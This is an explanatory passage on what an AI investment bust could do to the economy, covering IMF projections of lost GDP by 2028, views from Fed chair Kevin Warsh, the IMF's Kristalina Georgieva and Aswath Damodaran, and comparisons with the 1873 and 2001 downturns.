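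The IMF also modeled a bust, in which AI disappoints investors, companies cut their investment, and share prices fall steeply. By 2028 this would leave global GDP 1.1% lower and American output 1.8% lower, according to 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026). 凤凰网, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. Both reports can be right if the IMF assumed output would first run slightly above its main forecast. The IMF didn't say how likely a bust was.

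A loss of 1.8% would be painful but not catastrophic. Spread over two years, it would cut American growth from 2.3% to about 1.4% a year. If it came in one year, growth would drop to about 0.5%, and any further shock could cause a recession. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, is more pessimistic and thinks an AI crash could do more harm than the dotcom bust, according to The Decoder.

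Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, said in October that AI might change the economy more than anything else in his lifetime. He expected some setbacks, but thought AI would let the economy produce more without necessarily raising inflation. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, thought people were expecting too much too soon. She worried that they would pull their money out when productivity didn't jump immediately, even if the technology eventually delivered. Investors had pulled out of railroads and fiber networks before those technologies delivered.

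The damage also depends on who holds the debt. The slump that began in 1873 lasted more than five years, partly because banks failed and the United States had no central bank to lend to them. The 2001 recession lasted eight months. Telecom losses were enormous, but shareholders and bondholders bore most of them, and few banks were in danger. The funding plan in JPMorgan's analysis relies mainly on bonds and private credit, so an AI bust should look more like 2001, unless banks have lent heavily to the private credit funds.

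The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. It might not be able to respond as quickly to an AI bust. Consumer prices were rising 4.2% a year in May 2026, and in December JPMorgan still expected interest rates to go up.
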